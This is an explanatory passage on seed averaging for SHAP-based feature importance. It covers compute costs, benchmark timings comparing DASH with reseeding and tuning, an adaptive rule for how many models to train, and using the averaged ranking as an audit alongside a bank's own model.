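Seed averaging with 30 models takes 30 times as much computation to train and explain as a single model with fixed settings. The models are independent, so they can train at the same time on different machines. The extra computation is smaller when compared with ordinary tuning, which already trains many models. In the benchmark, one repetition took 44 seconds for the best of 30 tuned models, 140 seconds for DASH and 234 seconds for reseeding. Caraker and colleagues explain that DASH is faster than reseeding because it calculates SHAP values for about 12 models instead of 30. The timings are rough at best, since choosing the best of 200 tuned models took 249 seconds, longer than DASH, even though DASH also trains 200 models and then does more work.

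An analyst can save computation by training more models only where the order is in doubt. Caraker and colleagues suggest starting with five models, increasing to ten if any pair of features looks unstable, and to 25 if a pair is still borderline. From a survey of 37 datasets, they estimate that this takes about 12 models on average. They call it a practical heuristic because testing the same pair repeatedly raises the chance of declaring an order by luck. A pair such as perimeter and area will still end as a tie after 25 models, as it should.

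The average over 30 models may also assign importance to features that a bank's own model hardly uses. Caraker and colleagues therefore use the average as an audit. The bank keeps its own model's ranking, records the averaged ranking beside it, and reports as a group any features that swap ranks.
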